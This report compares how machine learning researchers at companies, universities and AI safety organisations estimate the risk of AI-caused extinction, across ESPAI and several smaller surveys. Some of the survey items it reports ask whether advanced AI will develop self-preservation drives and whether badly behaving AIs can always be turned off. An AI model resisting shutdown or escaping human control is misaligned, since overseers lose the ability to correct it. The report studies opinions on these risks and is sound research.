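# Differences in AI risk estimates by employer in surveys of machine learning researchers

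## What the surveys ask and how they sort respondents by employer

Since 2016, surveys of machine learning researchers have asked how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly severe disaster. Some of these surveys also compare answers by employer, which is of interest because each side in the debate about AI risk can accuse the other of bias. Researchers at companies that sell AI have a motive to think it safe, while those at organisations set up to prevent an AI disaster have a motive to think one likely.

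If employers do shape views in this way, we would expect surveys to show it, provided that both kinds of researcher answer the same question and the survey's employer categories identify the employers suspected of influencing views. Surveys don't necessarily meet either condition.

In this report, a respondent's risk estimate is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. The employer gap is the difference between the typical risk estimates of respondents with different kinds of employer.

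### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The main source of such estimates is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly the same questions each time. The 2023 round is a good example because *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes its recruitment, wording and results in detail. The 2023 answers are now three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

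The team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at the NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI conferences or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of these people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. In total, 2,778 people (a 15% response rate) had answered at least one question by the time the survey closed on 24 October 2023. The 2022 round drew on only two of these six venues and had 738 respondents.

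About 85% of the people contacted for AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) did not reply, which raises the possibility of participation bias, since those who answered may have held different views from those who did not. To try to limit this bias, the team put the addresses in random order, then offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everybody.

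The survey team also kept the invitation vague, giving the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, so people with strong views on extinction had little to react to. The invitation did link to earlier rounds and name some of the team's affiliations, so a curious recipient could have worked out more. Response rates still differed by employer.

About 95% of the respondents who began the survey finished it, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Most questions nonetheless have far fewer than 2,778 answers, because the team assigned them to random subsets of respondents to keep the survey to about 15 minutes. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method gives the usual size of a subset as 5 to 50% of respondents, and notes that readers have mistaken the low counts for a sign that people skipped the extinction questions. A random subset is a fair sample of everyone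 who took part, but dividing a subset of 655 people by workplace leaves even smaller groups for comparing employers.

### The risk questions and their answers

Each respondent who reached the end of the survey received one of three wordings of a question about extinction. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general wording gave the cause as "future AI advances", and the loss-of-control wording gave it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year wording added a time limit to the general one, "within the next 100 years".

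Every respondent received a separate question on long-run impact. Respondents were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The table combines results from the 2025 article and its preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

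| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment, general wording | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, loss-of-control wording | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, 100-year wording | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. A few high answers can raise the mean well above the median. Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 65%. The median is 5%, the mean is 16%, and four of the nine, or 44%, give at least 10%, which is close to what the general wording produced. If the highest answer rises from 65% to 95%, the mean rises to 19%, but the median and the share giving at least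 10% don't change.

Real answers to the extinction questions are skewed in this way, with many near zero and a long tail of higher ones. For the general wording, Grace and colleagues report an interquartile range of 19 points, the distance between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranked list. The lower answer cannot exceed the median of 5%, so the upper one must lie between 19% and 24%. About a quarter of respondents therefore gave something like 20% or more, which the median alone does not show.

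The size of an employer gap depends heavily on the statistic used to measure it. ESPAI's own split between industry and academia compares medians, which can miss a difference among the most worried people because two groups can share a median and still have quite different tails. A comparison of means will catch that difference, but a few extreme answers can also create a gap between means where most of the two groups agree. The share of respondents giving at least 10% counts an answer of 10% the same as one of 90%.

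Grace and colleagues describe this last statistic inconsistently. For the extinction questions, their text gives it as the share of people who answered "greater than" 10%, but their chart is labeled "10% or higher". The chart must be right, because the median answer to the loss-of-control wording is 10%, which means at most half of the answers can be above 10%, and the reported share is 51%.

The medians also can't be read together as one typical respondent's forecast. Each respondent's probabilities for the five outcomes in the HLMI question had to add up to 100%, but the medians, from the best outcome to the worst, were 10, 25, 20, 15 and 5%, which add up to 75%.

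These figures are respondents' guesses, not the results of modeling or long deliberation. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warned respondents in its introduction that many questions involved substantial uncertainty and asked for their current best guesses.

### Four kinds of employer

Academia covers universities and their institutes, including doctoral students. Industry covers all companies that employ researchers. Frontier companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models and are a small part of industry. Safety organisations work mainly to reduce risks from advanced AI. Some researchers, such as those in government laboratories, fit none of these labels, and a fair number fit more than one.

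In a questionnaire on the work of people with doctorates, the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES, 2023) tells anyone with two jobs to report the one that took more hours in a given week. By that rule, a professor who spends three days a week at a company and two at a university is counted as working in industry. The rule gives everyone a category, but hours are a poor guide to a professor's ties to a company, because one day a week there may bring in most of the professor's income and may be enough to see models the company has not released.

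Under the hours rule, a doctoral student on a summer internship counts as industry in July and as academia by October, the month in which ESPAI 2023 ran. A survey that takes its labels from the affiliations printed on papers could count the same student as industry long after the internship ended. ESPAI 2023 did have a gap between publication and survey, because it contacted people based on what they had published in 2022.

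Safety researchers at frontier companies are the hardest respondents to classify, because they work for a company but do the same kind of work as staff at safety organisations. If they worry more than their colleagues, counting them with the company raises its typical estimate and makes the gap between companies and safety organisations look smaller. Counting them with the safety organisations mixes people whose pay depends on an AI company's success with people whose pay does not. It is better to report a company's safety team as a separate group when there are enough respondents.

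ESPAI's published comparison is much coarser. The table of answers by employer in Grace and colleagues has two labels, industry and academia. It gives no group sizes and no rule for people who belong to both. In a separate check on who had replied, the team used public data to make a best guess at whether each of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents belonged to industry or academia.

"Industry" in a survey of authors also covers more than the companies at the centre of the public argument. The list includes anyone who published at the six venues, so its industry members work for chipmakers, banks, drug companies and internet firms as well as for the few companies that train frontier models. Frontier researchers whose employers keep their results private may never be listed. Grace and colleagues report no separate figure for frontier staff, but such a group could have little effect on the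 industry median. Suppose that one in ten industry respondents works at a frontier company and that all of them give very high estimates. The industry median would then be the 56th percentile of the other respondents' answers instead of the 50th. With many answers bunched at low percentages, it might still be 5%. The industry median is therefore weak evidence of what people at Anthropic or OpenAI think, whether their estimates are high or low.

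### Framing effects

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question. ESPAI's random assignment makes these effects measurable, because respondents who received different versions of a question otherwise differ only by chance. Respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away when they were given probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away when they were given years and asked for probabilities. They also put a 50% chance of automating all tasks at 2047, but a 50% chance of automating all occupations at 2116. The two events are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the difference.

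The risk estimates also vary with question wording, though less strongly. Loss of control is one of several ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave higher estimates, with a mean of 19.4% against 16.2%. Given the spread of answers and the size of each group, chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large, and the 2022 round found the same pattern (20.5% against 15.7%). Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the disaster easier to imagine. The HLMI question drew lower estimates, with a mean of only 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes, even though respondents had to assume that HLMI would arrive. They also had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have left less for the worst one.

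A far bigger shift comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to forecast better. In 2022 it held a forecasting tournament on existential risk and surveyed the public alongside it. The "public" here, as Williams explains in a post written with the institute, meant college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, gives the figures. When the question asked for a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and came with examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The ratio between the two is 750,000, or nearly six factors of ten. (Bouchard describes the question as one about human extinction by 2100, whereas Grace and colleagues, citing the same work, describe it as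 one about AI.)

The format and the examples changed together, so the result does not show which of them caused the difference. It also does not show which answer is closer to what people believe. In a reply to Bouchard, Connacher Murphy of the institute attributes the difference more to the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities than to phrasing.

AI Impacts doubts that the effect undermines ESPAI. A researcher who thinks the chance is one in a million but feels bound to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny probability, and those who had thought most about the subject gave somewhat higher numbers. The whole-number argument is sound for people who already have a tiny probability in mind, but it is weaker if people make up a number as they answer, because the scale can then influence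 the number they choose. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, though training in quantitative work may weaken it.

Question wording is less likely to distort a comparison between employers when both groups answer the same survey. If industry and academic researchers answer the same randomly assigned wordings, a format that inflates estimates inflates them for both groups, unless one group is more easily influenced. In comparisons across surveys, differences in wording can affect the gap directly, along with other differences between the surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted ESPAI's general wording for the audience of an event at Harvard University and found a mean of 50.5% before the event, three times the ESPAI figure. The audience had chosen to attend, the question had an added parenthesis, respondents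 picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. It is impossible to tell how much each of these contributed to the difference. The same problem arises when one survey polls the staff of safety organisations and another, with its own wording, polls academics.

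## Industry and academic researchers compared

Grace and colleagues report that industry and academic researchers in the 2023 round of ESPAI gave the same median risk estimate, 5%. This result shows no sign that industry researchers as a group dismiss the danger.

The result appears in one sentence of an appendix, without group sizes, means or a significance test. It is also unclear which of the three wordings of the extinction question the result covers. Across all respondents, the median was 10% for the loss-of-control wording and 5% for the other two, so the employer figures probably pool all three wordings or use the general one alone.

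The 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues has the same sentence and the same table of answers by employer. Before journal publication, the team reworded its description of how many industry researchers took part, but the figures for their answers are identical.

### Expectations of high-level machine intelligence

Every respondent received the question about the long-run impact of HLMI, so the employer groups should be largest for this question. The table gives the median probability for each of the five outcomes. It includes two regional groups for comparison, based on where respondents earned their undergraduate degrees.

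| Long-run impact | Industry | Academia | Degree from Asia | Degree from North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Industry researchers are slightly more hopeful than academic researchers. Their median is 2.75 points higher for an "extremely good" outcome and 5 points higher for one that is good on balance. The two groups have the same medians for the neutral and bad outcomes.

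The first of these differences seems fragile, given the industry median of 12.75%. The median of an even-sized group is the average of its two middle answers. Here those answers must add up to 25.5, so at least one was not a whole number, which is unusual in a survey where people favour round figures. Probably few people in the industry group gave answers between 10% and 15%, and a few different answers could have moved the median to either end of that range.

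The medians also do not show which outcomes industry researchers give less probability to offset their higher estimates for good outcomes. Mean probabilities add up to 100%, so a group with higher means for the good outcomes must have a lower mean for at least one other outcome. Medians need not add up to 100%, so they can fail to show which one. Industry researchers may well give less probability to bad outcomes on average, even though the table does not show it.

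Of the groups in the table, respondents with degrees from Asia gave the most optimistic median answers about HLMI, yet their median answer to the extinction question was 10%, twice that of respondents with degrees from North America or Europe. The median extinction estimate therefore varied more by region than by employer. If industry and academia recruit from different regions, a regional difference could create or hide a gap between employers, and the published tables do not separate the two effects.

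Some of the published breakdowns also need rechecking. According to Grace and colleagues, 71% of the 1,113 respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave an "extremely bad" outcome more than a 10% chance. But the table with the employer figures gives a median of 5% for that outcome among people who had thought more. If both figures describe the same people, at least one is wrong, because the first implies a median above 10%.

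The 71% figure looks like the mistake. It amounts to about 790 people, and the corresponding 34% of the 621 who had thought little adds about 210. Together they make up nearly all of the roughly 1,030 people in the whole sample who gave 10% or more, which would leave almost nobody who answered exactly 10% or who came from the other 970 respondents. The employer medians may be unaffected. The academic medians match those of the whole sample, as expected if most respondents were academics.

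### What equal medians prove

The median was 5% in both groups, so at least half of each group answered 5% or more. Grace and colleagues use the similarity between industry and academia to support their claim that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. The median is a sensible statistic for this claim because they treat 5% as nontrivial in the preprint, and it shows that the concern is not confined to universities.

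The medians for industry and academic researchers were both 5%, but medians can differ between surveys and between groups within a survey. In a 2019 survey of 524 researchers by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome from high-level machine intelligence was 2%. In ESPAI 2023, the median was 9% among people who had thought more about the extinction question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. A large enough difference between industry and academia would also have produced different medians.

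Two groups can have the same median even when their answers differ greatly. Suppose we survey two groups of 100 people. In each group, 40 people answer 1% and 20 answer 5%. The other 40 answer 10% in one group and 50% in the other, so both medians are 5%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 people answer | 1% | 1% |
| 20 people answer | 5% | 5% |
| 40 people answer | 10% | 50% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
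| Mean | 5.4% | 21.4% |
| Gave at least 10% | 40% | 40% |

The median is 5% in both groups, since each group's 50th and 51st answers, sorted by size, are both 5%. The share giving at least 10%, the other statistic that ESPAI reports for the extinction questions, is also the same in both groups. But the means differ by 16 points, and 40 people in group B think extinction is as likely as not, while nobody in group A does.

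ESPAI respondents in 2023 were less pessimistic than those in 2022, but the median did not reflect the difference. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI was 5% in both years, while the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

Because so many answers fall on the same few numbers, the median could also fail to show a general tendency to give low estimates. Suppose academics answer the general extinction wording as the whole sample did, with 47% giving at least 10%, and each industry researcher gives half the figure that a similar academic would. Answers of 10% become 5%, so 47% of the industry group still gives at least 5%, three points short of the half needed to keep the median at 5%. In a group of 200, that is six people, and chance differences in who took the survey would make up the shortfall about one time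 in five. An industry median of 5% is therefore weak evidence against even a halving of every estimate.

For seniority, Grace and colleagues published the share of each group giving at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, which is more useful than a median. The share was 62% among respondents with at least 100 citations and 51% among those with at least ten years in their field, and both are compatible with a median of 5%. The same shares for industry and academia would show whether their equal medians hide a difference of this size. Means would show more about the tails, which are not negligible, since one respondent in ten gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 25% chance.

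### Other rounds and the public data

Results from other years could show whether the equal medians in 2023 were due to chance. In their 2025 article, Grace and colleagues compare the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds for respondents as a whole but give employer figures only for 2023. Even with employer labels, the 2022 answers would be a poor basis for comparison because only 149 people answered the general version of the extinction question that year. If a quarter of them worked in industry, the industry median would be based on about 37 people.

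The 2024 round would be a better test because it came after another year of AI progress. The 2025 article doesn't include results from that round, so the equality it reports between industry and academic researchers applies only to October 2023.

A fuller comparison for 2023 may not require a new survey. Grace and colleagues have put the anonymised answers and the full set of questions online. If the file records where each respondent works, anyone can calculate the missing figures. If the team removed employers to protect respondents' identities, the team would have to calculate them.

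The analysis would first count the industry and academic answers to each wording of the extinction question. It could then compare the two groups' means, the shares of their answers above several thresholds, and their 75th and 90th percentiles. These percentiles would show a difference between the groups in the example above, which the medians would not.

For the general wording, Grace and colleagues give a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers spread) of 23 points. With 250 industry answers and 1,000 academic ones, the margin of error on the difference between the means would be about three points either way. Samples of that size would be enough to detect a gap of five points but could easily miss a gap of one or two.

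With individual answers, an analyst could also compare industry and academic researchers who earned their degrees in the same region or had thought about the subject a similar amount. Some of these groups would be small, but if the employer gap stayed near zero in each, region or prior thought would be less likely to be hiding a difference.

Other questions in the survey could also help compare the two groups. In ESPAI, 55% of the 671 people asked said that concerns about future AI risks were "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" due to misunderstandings of AI research. On a separate question, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it had at the time. If industry researchers were more dismissive of risk, we might expect them to blame misunderstanding more often and to be less supportive of prioritising safety research. A consistent difference across several questions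 would be more convincing than a small gap on one.

### The University College London survey

A larger survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), did find differences between researchers in companies and universities, but reported none on extinction. A team at University College London collected names from 43,325 papers, dated January 2020 to February 2024, on an online preprint repository. The team chose the repository because researchers in companies and the public sector use it as well as academics. The papers had 165,226 authors. The team e-mailed 99,516 of them, selected at random, and offered no payment.

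The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, so its answers are less than a year newer than those of ESPAI 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The final dataset contains 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited, so participation bias could be substantial. Of these respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or the public sector, so fewer than 980 worked at companies.

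The survey asked people to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, and 3,718 did so. It did not ask for the probability of extinction. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three per answer. Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of answers (about 126). The most common categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

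The survey team presents this as evidence that researchers are not very worried about extinction. Its summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". That conclusion is too strong, because a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

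ESPAI's respondents held this mixture of views. Of those asked about eleven troubling scenarios, 86% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh by extreme concern. Yet the survey's median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%. The low count in the London survey is therefore compatible with ESPAI's risk estimates.

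The 3.4% also depends on how the team drew its categories. The team put answers about whether people can align or control AI in a separate category (4.0%), and answers about humans losing their agency or meaning to automation in another (1.0%). ESPAI's extinction questions touch on both subjects. Together, the three categories make up at most 8.4%, since one answer can belong to several. That is still a small minority, but it is more than twice 3.4%.

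O'Donovan and colleagues argue that ESPAI's method of asking experts for the probability of a catastrophe hides the uncertainty and diversity among researchers and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. A single percentage does hide how unsure a person is, although the spread of ESPAI's answers shows plenty of disagreement between people. A question that asks for only one worry, meanwhile, leaves out a person's second-greatest worry. Measuring how risk estimates differ by employer requires a question like ESPAI's, which asks for a probability.

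### Differences between companies and universities

The London team expected answers to differ by sector, because employers differ in their circumstances and incentives. In the open answers, 7% of researchers in companies named hype as a worry, against 4% of those in universities and research organisations. Jobs came up in 9% of company answers and 7% of university ones. Almost no researchers in companies named the environment, compared with 2% of those in universities.

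The team counted a difference as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time between groups that were really alike. Across 51 categories, that standard would produce two or three false differences on average even if the groups were identical. The team reports a probability of 0.00002 for hype and the environment, which is far too small for chance to explain those differences. It gives no such figure for jobs, where the two-point difference could well be due to chance.

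The result on hype is evidence against seeing company researchers simply as salespeople for AI. Across the survey, 10% of those who doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable named hype as a worry, compared with 2% of those who thought it inevitable. (The survey did not define AGI, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) Perhaps many researchers in ordinary companies spend their time dealing with inflated expectations, but the survey cannot confirm this because it had no question about why people named a worry.

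Company researchers agreed more often than academics that the public is too worried about AI's risks. This is consistent with the slightly more hopeful medians for industry in ESPAI. But the statement covers every kind of AI risk, so a researcher could agree because they think the public worries too much about chatbots or privacy, and still give a substantial probability to extinction. Similar shares of both groups agreed that most people do not understand AI's potential risks and that computer scientists are the best placed to understand them.

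O’Donovan and colleagues report no sector difference for existential risk, but the sectors may still differ. If people outside universities mentioned this risk at the average rate, they would account for only about 29 of the 126 mentions, and some of those people work in the public sector. A modest difference would be hard to detect with so few answers.

Researchers' concerns differed more clearly by their beliefs about AGI than by their employer. Among those who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

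### Views on slowing AI development

Sandle (2026) reported in November 2026, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The figure combines all respondents, so it cannot be used to compare industry and academic researchers.

A researcher's view on slowing AI development is also not an estimate of its risk. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might want a slowdown because they consider even 1% far too high, or because they worry about AI's effect on jobs. Another who puts it at 20% might oppose a slowdown because they believe less careful developers would take the lead.

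Earlier surveys found less support for going slower, but they asked different questions. ESPAI 2023 asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those respondents, 35% chose slower progress, 38% chose faster progress, and 27% chose the current speed. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten researchers in the London survey said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. Those four in ten could easily include people who were content with the current speed. The three results may reflect growing support for restraint, but differences in wording and participants make it impossible to say how much.

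It would be useful to split survey answers on whether to slow frontier AI development by employer, even if industry and academic researchers gave identical risk estimates, because the two groups could still disagree about slowing down. A slowdown would directly affect the business of some companies, while giving a high risk estimate on an anonymous survey doesn't commit respondents to anything.

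## Researchers at AI safety organisations compared with others

People who work on AI safety seem to differ from other researchers far more than industry researchers differ from academics. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked all three groups whether catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry researchers 3.57.

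The evidence for this gap is limited. The average for safety staff appears to come from seven people, and Field did not ask anyone for a probability of extinction. Other surveys have asked for probabilities, but only from safety staff.

### Field's survey

Field e-mailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of the people contacted had published at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the ERA fellowship, an AI research programme in Cambridge, England. Field was a fellow there when he ran the survey, and most of the safety researchers who responded came from the fellowship.

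Respondents chose the group that best described their current work. Someone doing safety research at a university or an AI company could count as a safety researcher, so the survey compares kinds of work more than kinds of employer.

The nine statements came from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts about existential risk. Field used the language model Claude to extract the experts' main objections, then turned the nine most common into statements, some worded in favour of taking the risk seriously. The table shortens a few of the statements, and its last column gives the share of all respondents who agreed or strongly agreed.

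| Statement | Safety | Academia | Industry | All who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 42% |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | 57% |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 27% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 37% |
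| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 43% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 35% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 51% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 17% |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 77% |

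Safety researchers were much more likely to think that existing methods could produce AGI, which Field defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Academics and industry researchers mostly doubted this. Someone who expects AGI to need methods not yet invented has a reason to worry less, even if they think AGI would be hard to control. AI has improved a great deal since the survey, so the doubters might answer differently now.

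The groups were closer on whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself, a central step in many arguments for extinction risk. Industry researchers were also at least as firm as safety researchers in rejecting the claim that safety work wastes time.

On average, industry researchers leaned towards agreeing both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is possible but finds the public warnings exaggerated could give both answers. The answers can't be converted into risk estimates, because a researcher who puts the risk at 5% could call it overstated when thinking of people who say 50%, or not overstated when thinking of people who say zero.

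### The size of the safety group

Field does not say how many people are in each group, but we can infer it from the averages. Every rating is a whole number, so a group's average must be a whole number divided by the number of people in the group. One of the safety averages, 1.57, fits 11 divided by 7, and no other group size below 14 produces it. The other eight safety averages also fit a group of seven. All nine industry averages fit a group of 14 (3.57 is 50 divided by 14), and all nine academic averages fit a group of 55.

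Other figures in the survey support this inference. Field reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% were in other roles. The chart showing these percentages gives a total of 111 people, but the percentages fit a total of 86, split into 57, 14, 8 and 7. That is close to the 87 people who, according to Field, reached the final third of the survey. Perhaps one of the eight safety researchers did not rate the statements.

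Even with seven people, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The standard error of a difference between two averages measures how much it would typically vary by chance from one sample to another. If both groups have the same standard deviation *s*, the formula is

standard error = *s* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes. For the statement on overstated risks, Field gives a standard deviation of 1.19 across all respondents. With groups of 7 and 14, the standard error is about 0.55, so the gap of 2.0 between safety and industry researchers is 3.6 standard errors wide. Chance seldom produces a gap of more than two.

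The gap between industry and academia is 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.36, so the true difference could easily be zero, or industry researchers could be almost a full point more sceptical. Field's survey is too small to test ESPAI's finding that the medians for industry and academia are equal.

These calculations treat each group as a random sample, an assumption that poorly fits the safety researchers. Most came from one fellowship, where they may have read the same papers and discussed them together, so their seven answers probably provide less information than seven answers from people at unconnected organisations. They had also chosen to work on AI safety, an example of job selection. The sample can't show whether senior staff elsewhere would answer the same way.

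Participation bias could have made the gap look smaller than it is. Field suspects that people already interested in safety were more likely to respond. If so, the academics and industry researchers in the survey were more worried than their colleagues.

### Familiarity with safety concepts

Field also asked how well respondents knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. A third of them had never heard of the AI alignment problem, or had only heard of it. (The term refers to the problem of getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably.) The shares were higher for the more specialised terms:

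- 58% for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.
- 63% for instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation.
- 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

Among academics, the figures were 30% for alignment and 63%, 70% and 80% for the other three terms. Field gives no percentages for the other groups, but reports that industry researchers had also rarely heard of the last two terms. Safety researchers knew the safety terms better than the other groups did and the machine learning terms slightly less well.

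In Field's survey, 21% of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or knew a fair amount about it, and another 16% or so knew a little. The abstract mistakenly reports the 21% as the share who had heard of the term at all. People can also accept the idea without knowing the term, since about half of all respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation.

The respondents who were least concerned about AI risk tended to be the least familiar with safety terms. The published correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated is modest, at −0.23, although Field calls the relationship strong. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a perfect negative one. Squaring −0.23 gives about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in answers.

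The difference was larger on whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Of the respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the others. Some of this difference comes from the safety researchers. Field reports that 23% of the 111 respondents knew the term, which is about 26 people, of whom about four agreed. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average would have been higher than 1.29 if even one had answered 4 or 5. If all seven knew the term, about 21% of the other 19 people who knew it agreed. That is still about half of 41%, but in a group this small the difference could be due to chance.

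A correlation also can't show whether learning about safety makes people worry or whether worried people choose to learn about it. Field's survey included a small experiment on this, in which each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. One was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who has written about the difficulty of alignment, and another was a *WIRED* article that avoided AGI and existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but too little to rule out chance. A few minutes' reading may have much less effect than months of study.

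### Surveys of safety staff in 2020 and 2021

Two older surveys asked safety staff for probabilities. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran the first in August 2020 and published a summary in 2021. They invited 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations, along with some independent researchers, and 75 responded (56%).

Among safety staff, the median estimated probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. For a catastrophe within 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean 12%. The blogger Scott Alexander, writing about the full paper before its release, reports in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

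Clarke and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe more broadly than ESPAI defines its outcome. Their definition covered extinction and any future in which humanity falls permanently and drastically short of its potential because it used AI badly, even if people survive and stay in control.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety organisation, ran the second survey in May 2021. About 117 people received it and 44 answered (38%). Bensinger sent it directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at five other organisations passed it on to colleagues who worked on long-term AI topics.

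*Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* gives the wording of Bensinger's two questions. Bensinger first asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The second question changed the cause to AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

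The medians below come from the individual answers, which Bensinger published. One person who named no employer gave ranges instead of single figures, so the table leaves that answer out.

| Employer | Answers | Too little safety research | AI not doing what was intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 12.5% | 26% |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 10 | 10% | 15% |
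| Open Philanthropy, a funder | 4 | 17.5% | 42.5% |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% |
| No employer named | 16 | 20% | 35% |

The largest difference in the table is between MIRI and everyone else. On the second question, the five MIRI respondents gave a mean estimate of 80%, compared with 28% for the 22 people who named another employer. A survey's results for "safety researchers" therefore depend heavily on how many MIRI staff take part. OpenAI's respondents had a higher median than those at the Oxford institute, which had no AI products to sell, but six people are too few to rule out chance.

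People who knew the field well misjudged its views in both directions. In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a disaster much like the one in the first question. In 2021, only 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers from those organisations did so. One forum user predicting the survey's results guessed too low, with means of 40% for MIRI staff and 7% for others on the first question. The actual means were 70% and 19%.

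Many respondents had little confidence in their estimates. One wrote that a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could shift their answers by tens of percentage points.
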